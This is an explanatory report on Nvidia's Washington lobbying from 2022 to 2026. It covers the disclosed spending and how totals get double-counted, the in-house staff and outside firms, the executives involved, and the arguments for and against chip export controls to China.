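# Nvidia's Washington lobbying operation and the people who run it

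## Nvidia's lobbying spending and what the filings show

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the processors that run most of the world's large AI systems. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, slightly more than double the figure a year earlier. Most of that revenue comes from companies that buy its chips for data centres. For years, the federal government took little interest in which countries those data centres were in.

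That changed in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, extended them to the most capable AI chips. Export controls require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, or forbid the sale outright. Under the new rules, sellers needed a licence to ship chips to China if the chips exceeded certain levels of computing power and of data speed between chips. Nvidia's best data-centre products exceeded those limits, so the company designed weaker chips for Chinese buyers. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* that the restrictions had cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales.

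Such rules are worth lobbying over because BIS can redraw the thresholds without a vote in Congress, the White House can instruct it to do so, and Congress can overrule both with a statute. Nvidia had no federal lobbyists as late as mid-2022, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. It resumed federal lobbying in December 2022, two months after the chip rules, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*.

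### What a company has to disclose

Most of what the public knows about Nvidia's lobbying spending comes from reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995. The act defines a lobbyist, roughly, as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over three months, spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. The lobbyist's employer must register. An outside lobbying firm registers separately for each client, as The Vogel Group did in its *Lobbying Registration* for Nvidia, effective August 2025. A company with lobbyists on its own payroll (in-house lobbyists) uses the same form but registers as its own client and ticks a box labelled "Self". Small operations are exempt under thresholds that, since 2025, have been $3,500 a quarter in income from a client for a firm and $16,000 a quarter in expenses for a company.

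Registrants then report every quarter, giving a single good-faith dollar estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. An outside firm reports its income from the client. A company reports its expenses, including payments to outside firms, and many published totals are wrong because they overlook this. Registrants also list issue codes, a description of the issues, the lobbyists' names and earlier government jobs, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. They do not have to disclose which officials the lobbyists met, when they met, what the lobbyists asked for, or how the money was divided among issues.

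### The figures from 2022 to 2026

| Period | Disclosed spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None before December | Any December spending is in the next row |
| 2023 | About $600,000 | Remainder of a running total |
| 2024 | $640,000 | Two outside firms |
| 2025, first quarter | $940,000 | In-house report |
| 2025, second quarter | $620,000 | Remainder of a running total |
| 2025, third quarter | $1.9 million | In-house report |
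| 2025, fourth quarter | $1.44 million, also $1.46 million | In-house report, probably amended |
| **2025, whole year** | **$4.90 to $4.97 million** | Depends on amendments |
| 2026, first quarter | $1.29 million | In-house report |
| 2026, second quarter | $1.25 million | In-house report |
| 2026, third quarter | Part of $7.5 million | Combined figure for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic |

The 2023 figure is calculated from Issue One's count of $6.19 million for December 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting its figures for 2025 ($4.95 million) and 2024 ($640,000) leaves $600,000 for 2023 and the last weeks of 2022.

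Nvidia paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. At that rate, the two firms' fees for the year would be $640,000, which equals Nvidia's 2024 total. That total therefore appears to include no spending on an in-house operation.

In 2025 Nvidia filed its own lobbying reports. Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks company disclosures, logged $940,000 for the first quarter. Legis1, a legislative data service, gives $1.9 million for the third quarter and $3.46 million for the first three together, which leaves $620,000 for the second. Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* put Nvidia's spending for the first half of 2025 at $1.6 million, up 388% on the first half of 2024. Two firms at $80,000 each per quarter make $320,000 for the first half of 2024, and a 388%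 rise from there gives about $1.56 million, which matches the total for the first two quarters of 2025.

Published totals for the year still differ slightly. With Quiver Quantitative's $1.44 million for the fourth quarter, the four reports add up to $4.90 million, the figure DeepLearning.AI used. Issue One has $4.95 million, and the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence on government, has $4.97 million. Amendments probably explain the differences. Quiver Quantitative also logged a fourth-quarter report of $1.46 million with the same description of issues, and Congress.wiki, a site that indexes lobbying filings, lists amended in-house reports for a first and a third quarter. One guess that would match both higher totals is that those two amendments added $50,000 between them, which would bring the year to $4.95 million with the lower fourth-quarter figure and $4.97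 million with the higher one.

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 to $4.97 million. The new figure is 7.8 times the old one, an increase of 677%, so "nearly eight times" and "a sevenfold increase" are both fair descriptions of the same growth. Most of the increase happened in a single year. Nvidia spent nearly two-fifths of that year's total between July and September, while both chambers had their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, pending.

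### How to count the same money twice

From 2025 on, adding the outside firms' reports to Nvidia's own overstates its lobbying spending. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 in income from Nvidia for the fourth quarter of 2025, and the $1.44 million Nvidia reported for that quarter should already include this payment. Adding the two figures gives $1.56 million, which counts BGR's fee twice.

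The error grows over a year. The Nickles Group, another outside firm, reported $320,000 from Nvidia across four quarterly filings, according to Congress.wiki. Adding a sum of that size to the in-house total of $4.97 million would raise the year's figure to $5.29 million by counting the same spending twice. The 2024 total includes no in-house report, so adding the firms' income together is the correct method for that year.

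The newest figures may have this problem. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives the companies' own totals for that quarter as $1.25 million for Nvidia, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.97 million for Anthropic, which add up to $4.42 million. The extra $1.7 million could well be outside firms' income. Nvidia's third-quarter spending can't be estimated from the $7.5 million until someone separates the companies' own totals from any such income.

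### One report, field by field

On 20 April 2026 NVIDIA (2026) filed its in-house lobbying report for January to March, disclosing expenses of $1,290,000. The report lists the same five lobbyists under each of its five issue codes: trade, energy, labour and antitrust, the computer industry, and defence.

Nvidia named bills only in its trade entry: the Chip Security Act (on verifying where exported chips are), the AI OVERWATCH Act (on a role for Congress in reviewing chip exports), the Remote Access Security Act (on foreign use of controlled chips over a network) and the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. It also listed the implementation of the Export Control Reform Act and amendments to the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS maintains. Under the other four codes, the company wrote that no specific legislation was pending and described its business in phrases such as "semiconductor design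 & fabrication, and artificial intelligence".

On trade, the lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The filings list the Energy and Defense departments under their own issue codes. They do not name the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) because Nvidia entered its parent department, Commerce, instead.

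The filing does not show whether Nvidia wanted the Chip Security Act passed, killed or reworded. The LDA did not require the company to state a position on the bill or to split the $1.29 million among the five issue codes. Congress.wiki divides each report's amount evenly across its issues, which would put $258,000 each on energy and trade, but those figures are not evidence of how Nvidia's lobbyists spent their time.

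Nvidia's reports, read in sequence, show its declared lobbying spreading from the regulator to Congress. Under trade, its report for the first quarter of 2025 named no bills but did name BIS's interim final rule 00636, the January 2025 framework that would have capped chip exports to much of the world. By the fourth quarter Nvidia was naming the Chip Security Act and the NDAA for 2026, including one numbered Senate amendment, and by early 2026 the list had grown to four bills. The exact phrasing of such reports may be unreliable, however. In its report on work for Nvidia from July to September 2025, The Vogel Group (2025) stated that no legislation was pending "in 2025 Q1", apparently because it had pasted in a line from Nvidia's own report of two quarters earlier.

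Nvidia estimated its lobbying expenses using method C, which follows section 162(e) of the Internal Revenue Code, the section that lists the lobbying costs a business may not deduct from its taxable income. Companies may instead use the LDA's own definition of lobbying (method A). The tax definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the public about legislation, so a total that newspapers call "federal lobbying" can include some of each. It is narrower than the LDA's definition for the executive branch. It covers the White House, cabinet secretaries and their immediate deputies, but talking to the BIS staff who draft the chip rules might add nothing to the total.

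### Against other companies

Nvidia still spends modestly on lobbying by the standards of large technology companies. Issue One's totals for 2025 put Meta at $26.29 million, Alphabet at $16.62 million, Microsoft at $10.1 million, Nvidia at $4.95 million and OpenAI at $2.99 million. Nvidia's spending stood out for its growth, but it made up less than a twentieth of the total in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026).

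For one quarter, from July to September 2025, Nvidia's lobbying spending came close to Microsoft's, at $1.9 million to Microsoft's $2 million. Apple spent $2.5 million, Google $3.6 million, Amazon $4.4 million and Meta $5.8 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). By the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia's spending had fallen to $1.25 million, well behind Anthropic's, while Amazon spent about $4.36 million.

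These comparisons are approximate because sources report different totals for the same companies. The Next Web puts Google's spending for that second quarter at $3.57 million, while Issue One puts spending by its parent company, Alphabet, at $5.3 million. For Microsoft, the figures are $2.69 million and about $3 million. The two sources presumably differ over which subsidiaries or outside firms to include. They agree on Nvidia's figure, which makes it one of the safer ones to quote.

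These sums are tiny relative to Nvidia's revenue. At the rate of the quarter that ended in July 2026, the company takes in $4.97 million about every seven minutes. It could have outspent Meta in any of these years with no noticeable effect on its finances, so its lobbying budget is a poor measure of how much it cares about export policy.

### Trade associations and the $10.5 million

Some of the lobbying that serves Nvidia's interests appears in other organisations' reports. NVIDIA's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) lists the company's US trade associations for 2025, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the Information Technology Innovation Council and TechNet. By the Revolving Door Project's count, the SIA spent $1.82 million on federal lobbying that year, the Council $2.88 million and TechNet $1.97 million. The total of $6.67 million is more than Nvidia reported for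 itself, but it can't simply be credited to Nvidia, because most of the money came from other members and much of it went on other subjects. Nvidia also states in the document that belonging to an association, or sitting on its board, does not mean the company agrees with its position on any issue.

Adding Nvidia's lobbying total to the SIA's may also count some spending twice. The tax-law definition covers the share of a member's dues that an association spends on lobbying, so if Nvidia applied method C in full, its total already includes its share of the SIA's lobbying. Nvidia's LDA reports do not show how large that share is. A shareholder resolution published by ICCR, an investor coalition that presses companies on social issues, urged Nvidia to expand its lobbying disclosure and noted that Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco and Salesforce each report every year what they pay trade associations for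 lobbying.

The largest number in circulation, nearly $10.5 million, concerns the SIA. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime SIA board member, had helped run a lobbying effort of that size to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. The sum cannot be Nvidia's own money or a single year of the SIA's spending. Nvidia reported less than half that amount for 2025. The SIA's $1.8 million for 2025, including $250,000 for outside firms, was the largest annual sum in its history, according to Turner's (2026) retelling of the CBS story in *Brian Mast*. At that rate, the association would need almost six years to spend $10.5 million.

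The total must therefore combine spending by more than one organization, from more than one year, or both. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, compared it with the LDA reports and found that they did not account for $3.7 million. For 2025, the defensible figures are $4.97 million from Nvidia and $1.82 million from the SIA, which add up to $6.79 million. The SIA's money belonged to an association with many members, whose board included Nvidia's general counsel. A longer period would close most of the gap. The sum reaches $10.2 million if it also includes Nvidia's two reports for the first half of 2026 and the SIA's $450,000 for the first quarter, and if the SIA spent the same amount in the second. It is unclear whether CBS counted this way.

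### Executives, publicity and the new PAC

The reports also contain little information about the company's most senior people. Neither Teter nor Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is among the five lobbyists listed in the report for early 2026. Yet DeepLearning.AI noted that Huang met President Trump a number of times in 2025, and CBS's sources said that Teter spoke to government officials, including the commerce secretary, several times a day. An executive who spends less than a fifth of the working week on lobbying need not register, so their absence from the list does not indicate a breach. Some of the cost of their time may belong in Nvidia's total. But the reports would not list a call from either of them to a cabinet secretary separately, and the call's influence would have little to do with its cost.

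The filings also leave out ordinary publicity, as long as it does not urge a view on legislation. At Nvidia's 2025 technology conference in Washington, Huang told the audience that the purpose of coming was "to inform and to be in service of the president", according to the Revolving Door Project. A company can spend any amount on such an event without it counting as lobbying.

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia also formed a federal political action committee (PAC), a registered fund that collects voluntary donations and passes them to candidates. *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (Lee, 2026) reported the PAC's formation that August, citing Bloomberg. Federal law bars corporations from giving their own money to candidates for Congress, but a corporation may run a PAC that its employees contribute to, and the PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Nvidia told its staff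 that Congress would soon make choices that could matter a great deal to AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*. The PAC reports its donations to the Federal Election Commission, so they will not count toward the quarterly lobbying totals.

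## The staff, executives and outside firms

Nvidia hired outside lobbyists first and registered its own more than two years later. Tiber Creek Group, a Washington lobbying firm, took on Nvidia as a client on 26 October 2022, within three weeks of the chip rules. Issue One dates the start of the lobbying to that December, which is consistent with the October date because a firm has 45 days to register a new client and Tiber Creek's deadline was 10 December.

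ProPublica's *Lobbying by NVIDIA Corporation* lists four people on an early engagement. It was probably Tiber Creek's, since its first quarterly report covered a fourth quarter. Two of the four, Tim Molino and Sean Richardson, used to work for Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who has written antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies. Drew Cantor handled communications for the Senate Republican Conference, and John Twomey worked at the health department during Trump's first term. None of their listed government jobs involved export controls. They lobbied Congress, the Commerce Department and its telecommunications agency.

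The Nickles Group, founded by the former Republican senator Don Nickles, started working for Nvidia on 1 June 2023. It charged about $27,000 a month, according to Congress.wiki. Until early 2025, these two firms seem to have been Nvidia's only registered lobbyists in Washington.

### The in-house team

Nvidia's own lobbying registration took effect on 31 March 2025, the last day of a quarter for which the company reported its own lobbying expenses. Its staff were therefore presumably lobbying well before then.

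The registration was probably Nvidia's first in-house one, although Issue One wrote that Nvidia "resumed" lobbying in 2022, which implies that it had lobbied before. Legis1 counted 44 Nvidia disclosures since 2015, worth $5.31 million, but filings since 2022 could account for all of them. Nvidia and its known outside firms would have filed about 34 registrations and quarterly reports between October 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, and the rest could be amendments and half-yearly reports on political contributions. The dollar total is about $610,000 more than Nvidia spent over those years. Outside firms would have earned roughly that much from Nvidia in the first nine months of 2025, so Legis1 may have counted their fees twice. If Nvidia did lobby before 2022, it did little, and an outside firm could have handled it.

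Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of external affairs, handles the company's lobbying filings. He posted the report for early 2026, and Nvidia's registration lists him as the contact. He is the only one of the five in-house lobbyists with no former government post listed on the form. Nvidia's September 2025 policy requires anyone who wants to lobby a government, testify for the company or commit it to a trade association to get prior approval from the government relations and legal departments, including Finkle, as vice president of external affairs, and the general counsel.

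In January 2025, Finkle, then vice president of government affairs, published a statement on Nvidia's website calling the Biden administration's new framework for chip exports "misguided". Members of Congress later asked about Nvidia's donation to the Trust for the National Mall, which was collecting money for the new White House ballroom. Finkle signed the reply, which described the gift as "a purely charitable contribution to a nonpartisan U.S. trust". He also belongs to an AI governance forum at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *Ned Finkle*.

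Finkle's position may have changed in June 2026, when Nvidia hired Bruce Andrews as chief external affairs officer. Their titles cover the same area of work, and Andrews's sounds more senior. Finkle probably kept at least the filing duties, because the registration record still listed him as the contact when it was updated on 7 July.

The other four lobbyists all came from government, two from Republican offices and two from Democratic ones. Their previous jobs are documented, but any access those jobs give them is an inference, since the filings don't show whom they call.

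Stewart Barber leads Nvidia's dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to *Stewart Barber, NVIDIA*, a biography from the chip-industry association SEMI. She advised Senator Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican who sat on the Intelligence Committee, before joining the Office of the US Trade Representative in July 2017. She was at the White House from March 2019 to January 2021. Her former colleagues include trade officials from Trump's first term, some of whom may have influence in his second.

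Zachary Isakowitz also served in the first Trump administration. His jobs at the Treasury included assisting the under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, whose office runs sanctions policy. Nvidia's report lists the Treasury among the departments the company lobbied on trade. From March 2021 to October 2023 he was legislative director and coalitions director for Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. During that time McCaul became chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export-control bills and is probably as useful to Nvidia as any committee in Congress.

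According to the filing, Flynn Rico-Johnson left Klobuchar's office in October 2018 and worked for a year at a Commerce Department body that provides a communications network for emergency services. Rico-Johnson then spent nearly five years with Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, and a year at the Federal Communications Commission, ending in June 2025. These dates don't support Legis1's report that Nvidia hired Rico-Johnson from Klobuchar's office, which Legis1 took as a sign that the company expected antitrust trouble. The Matsui years look more relevant. She and McCaul introduced the House version of the CHIPS for America Act in 2020, the forerunner of the law that subsidises American chip factories. Nvidia therefore employs a former aide to each of that bill's lead House sponsors.

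David Shahoulian is the better fit for antitrust. He spent about eleven years, in two stints, working for Representative Zoe Lofgren and the House Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust law, and finished as a chief counsel. Lofgren represents part of San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters. Shahoulian also served twice at the Department of Homeland Security, as deputy general counsel and, for much of 2021, as an assistant secretary. The department's investigators work on smuggling cases, so he should at least know how that part of the government operates.

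Several of these people had lobbied on chips before Nvidia hired them. Barber worked for the SIA and represented Intel on export controls. Isakowitz lobbied for the SIA, and Shahoulian for Intel. No one on the team appears to have worked at BIS.

### Three more firms in 2025

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and members of both parties in Congress objected. Nvidia hired three more firms around that time.

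| Registrant | Start date | Reported fee from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Tiber Creek Group | 26 October 2022 | $80,000 a quarter in early 2024 |
| The Nickles Group | 1 June 2023 | $80,000 a quarter |
| Nvidia, in-house | 31 March 2025 | Does not apply |
| The Vogel Group | 5 August 2025 | $40,000 for the third quarter of 2025 |
| BGR Government Affairs | 14 August 2025 | $120,000 for the fourth quarter of 2025 |
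| Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck | Between August and October 2025 | – |

The Brownstein date is an estimate. Legis1's account of the firm's registration mentions the revenue-sharing deal, which dates from August, and its review of third-quarter filings already included Brownstein among Nvidia's firms.

BGR was the most expensive of the firms with known fees, at $40,000 a month. The five lobbyists listed in BGR Government Affairs' report had all worked for Republicans. Two of them, Erskine Wells and Joseph Lai, came from the office of Senator Roger Wicker, where Wells had been deputy chief of staff and Lai legislative director. Wicker chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the NDAA. Nvidia hired BGR while that bill was pending and some senators wanted to attach chip-export limits to it, so it may well have chosen the firm for its ties to Wicker.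 Lai and another BGR lobbyist, Dan Greenwood, had also handled relations with Congress for the White House, and Greenwood had done the same for the National Security Council.

Nvidia's Democratic lobbyists came from Brownstein, whose team of ten includes Nadeam Elshami, a former chief of staff to the Democratic leader in the House, and Alice Lugo, once chief counsel to Senator Bob Menendez. The Republicans include John Reising, a former deputy chief of staff to the House majority leader, and an Edward Randall Royce. Legis1 presumes that this is Ed Royce, the former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the name matches. If so, one of Nvidia's lobbyists introduced the House version of the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, whose implementation Nvidia lists in its reports.

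The Vogel Group registered six lobbyists. Alex Vogel was chief counsel to Bill Frist when Frist led the Senate, and Kathryn Hendrickson was deputy chief of staff at the Office of the US Trade Representative, where Barber also worked. The registration covers trade and the computer industry, but the firm's first report lists only defence.

Vogel's and BGR's reports list only the House and Senate. Nvidia's in-house report for early 2026 also lists the White House policy councils and several departments. Apparently, the two firms lobbied only Congress in late 2025, and Nvidia left the administration to its own staff.

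Nvidia's lobbying operation is still small, with about 30 people across the in-house team and the named lobbyists at Tiber Creek, Vogel, BGR and Brownstein. Issue One counted 111 lobbyists for Alphabet and 86 for Meta in the second quarter of 2026.

### Huang, Teter and Andrews

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, runs the lobbying operation for Jensen Huang. His background is in technology law rather than Washington politics. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Tim Teter* describes an engineering graduate who litigated patent and technology cases for more than two decades, most recently as a partner at the law firm Cooley, before joining Nvidia in January 2017. He oversees the government affairs team from the company's headquarters in California, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). His seat on the association's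 board gave him a second channel for lobbying.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026) puts Nvidia's legal, lobbying and compliance operations under Teter. Huang testified to House members on 1 December 2026 that Teter ran export compliance, customer checks and dealings with government agencies, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026). This account of the testimony comes from a summary by the committee's Republican majority, and Huang had an obvious interest in placing the responsibility with someone else. Still, the account agrees with the other descriptions of Teter's job.

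The arrangement puts one executive in charge of both complying with the export rules and trying to change them. One argument for it is that lawyers who apply a rule every day know where it works badly. But a compliance officer sometimes has to tell the company to turn down a sale, which is harder for someone who also has to win permission for more sales. Nvidia had no separate compliance chief as of 10 November 2026, according to *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026).

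Andrews became Nvidia's senior lobbyist in Washington on 11 June 2026. He had run government affairs at Intel under its former chief executive Pat Gelsinger and had been an official in Obama's Commerce Department, so he knows the department that contains BIS from the inside. Cherney reports in *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs* that he reports to Teter, not to Huang. The hire therefore added a layer of management in Washington but left control in California.

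News of the appointment came out on 11 June, the day the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had invited Huang to testify about export controls and Nvidia's business in China. He did not testify in public until December. The timing of the announcement was probably a coincidence, as the committee sent its invitation only a week beforehand and companies seldom fill such a post that fast.

Christopher George, a former Intel executive who had advised the government on AI infrastructure, also joined Nvidia that summer as vice president of its public sector business, according to GovConWire's *Christopher George Joins NVIDIA as Public Sector VP*. His role is on the business side, and he is not listed among the company's registered lobbyists for early 2026.

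### Why Huang and Teter are not on the list

Neither Huang nor Teter is on the list for early 2026, and Andrews arrived too late to be included. The LDA has a high threshold of a fifth of working time, which is ten hours in a 50-hour week. Preparation and research for lobbying contacts count towards it.

Huang is unlikely to reach that threshold while running a company of Nvidia's size, however important his meetings are. In December 2025 he met President Trump and then, behind closed doors, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Fortune (2025). A day of such meetings takes up little of a quarter. He also sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, which the Revolving Door Project argues lets him lobby Trump in person. The LDA does not count what members say in the course of such a council's work as lobbying.

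Teter's case is less clear. CBS News' sources said he spoke to officials several times a day, and a few long calls plus the preparation for them could fill two hours. But a general counsel also talks to the government about many matters the LDA doesn't cover, such as investigations and answers to an agency's questions. Whether he should have registered depends on the length and subject of those calls, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

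### The advisers for December 2026

Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned as chief executive little more than a week before he was due in Congress. The chairmen and senior Democrats of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China questioned him in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and did the same with Teter the next day. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony* that Huang's public hearing before the Senate Banking Committee followed on 3 December.

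Nvidia retained Joshua A. Levy, a lawyer who specialises in congressional investigations, according to Scott (2026), in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Builds Lobbying Army*. Washington lawyers usually prepare a witness with "murder boards", mock hearings in which colleagues play the lawmakers, interrupt and deliberately misstate the witness's answers. BGR and Brownstein had already worked for Nvidia for more than a year, so Scott is misleading in presenting them, along with Levy, as part of a rapid response to the crisis. Scott also attributes the choice of firms to their Democratic ties, because Democrats take over the committees in January 2027. That explanation fits Brownstein better than BGR, whose Nvidia team was entirely Republican at the end of 2025.

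Joon Kim, a former prosecutor, leads the board's separate inquiry into Huang. He works for the directors and has no part in presenting Nvidia's case to Congress.

Little of this work will appear in the lobbying reports. Under the LDA, testimony to a committee, replies to a subpoena and written answers to lawmakers' requests do not count as lobbying contacts. Levy would not have to register for helping with them, and Nvidia could leave his fees out of its quarterly total.

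## What Nvidia argues and what its critics answer

In speeches, blog posts and testimony, Nvidia's executives have said what the company wants from Washington, which its lobbying reports don't show. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that American buyers should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than buyers in any other country (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

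The first of these principles rests on the argument that export controls help create the Chinese competitor they are meant to hold back. Developers write AI programs for a particular family of chips, and for Nvidia's they use CUDA, a software platform the company has been building for about 20 years. Programs written for CUDA give their users a reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they will write for the chips of Huawei, its most formidable Chinese rival, and Huawei will gain both revenue and a base of software. Huang expects China to export the chips and software together once the package is complete.

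### The "diffusion" rule

Finkle used a version of this argument in January 2025 against the Biden administration's framework of export caps, known as the "AI diffusion" rule. In his statement for Nvidia, he wrote that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", since it covered technology already found in gaming PCs, and that it would weaken American companies abroad. He also objected that the administration had drafted the rule's more than 200 pages in secret and "without proper legislative review".

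The Biden White House had much the same goal as Nvidia. They disagreed over what conditions Washington should attach to a sale. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*, but it also wanted to agree security standards with AI companies and foreign governments. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) reported that officials presented the AI-export rule as a way to make sales to friendly countries easier.

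Later events weaken Finkle's claim about security. The smuggling case that has caused Nvidia the most trouble concerns a company in Singapore. Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, also cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Controls on direct sales to China do not cover either route. The diffusion rule did target third countries, though a smuggler could still buy chips within its caps.

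### Huawei and the Chinese market

Huang made the case about Huawei on 3 December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He argued that the United States had conceded the world's second-largest technology market without setting back China's AI industry (CSIS transcript, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025). He said China's chip industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30%. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei grew large in a protected home market and then sold its equipment across China's Belt and Road countries.

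At those rates, China would close a tenfold gap in about five years. But Huang did not say whether he meant revenue, chips or computing power, and an industry that starts small can double for a while without catching up. He also agreed with his host, John Hamre, that Beijing halves the energy costs of its chip companies. A government that subsidises chipmakers so heavily would probably keep doing so whether or not Nvidia sold in China. China had also banned Nvidia's products, as Huang pointed out, so lifting the American controls alone would not win the market back.

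Supporters of the controls start from the claim that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. Huang's own comparison of the two countries at the same event gives their argument some support.

| Layer of the AI industry | Huang's assessment in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the United States |
| Chips | The United States is several generations ahead |
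| Infrastructure | China builds far faster |
| Models | The best US models lead by about six months, but China is well ahead in open-source models |
| Applications | The Chinese public is much more favourable to AI |

Chips are the only layer where Huang said, without qualification, that the United States was far ahead. He also said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If he is right, a shipment of chips immediately supplies the main thing China is short of, whereas any damage to Huawei's business takes years. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, stressed the importance of export controls to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). He spoke at the June hearing that Huang had declined to attend.

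As a compromise, Huang proposes keeping the newest chips in the United States and letting older generations compete abroad with the government's permission. When he put this to Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, at the December 2026 hearing, she called it "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Nvidia's principle of serving American buyers first resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill the company did not want. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the bill, which would have required chipmakers to follow that principle. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang "lobbied hard to kill" the export provisions in the 2025 defence bill, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News's *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). Scott said that export bills by Banks and other Republicans belonged in the next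 defence bill, and told Huang he hoped for his "full throated" support.

### Research money

Huang also argues that foreign sales pay for research, which keeps American technology ahead and the country rich enough to fund its military. This is the weakest part of his case. The restrictions had cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales, about half its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A company growing that fast is unlikely to be short of research money. Nvidia also agreed to give the US Treasury 25% of its revenue from H200 sales to China, according to the Revolving Door Project, so those sales contribute less to research than its other sales. The argument is stronger when applied to Huawei, which can use the money Chinese buyers spend on its products to pay for its own research.

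### Chips and the Chinese military

Warren told the hearing that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to Chinese military companies. Her number probably comes from licence data that Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published in November 2026. *Inside this week's Jensen-palooza on the Hill* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China out of 3.4 million requested. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies.

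These are approvals, so deliveries may be lower. The Pentagon's designation is evidence of a company's ties to the armed forces and does not show that soldiers use its chips. But Nvidia can't easily show that they don't. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that their users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was "a real problem".

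Nvidia answers more broadly that the government sets policy and the company complies. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, therefore also criticizes the government. In *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026), he asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its security concerns or vetted and rejected H200 applications. A White House spokesman told Newsweek that the administration had consistently reserved the most advanced chips for American innovators.

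### Smuggling, and Huang's change of position

For years Huang and Nvidia said that the company's most advanced chips were not reaching China illegally. At CSIS in December 2025, Huang joked about the idea, saying that one of Nvidia's data-centre systems weighs two tons and costs $3 million, and that a smuggler would need enough of them to fill a football field. "I really would love to see it," he said. His example was Nvidia's largest equipment, but the company's chips also go into servers small enough to fit in a crate.

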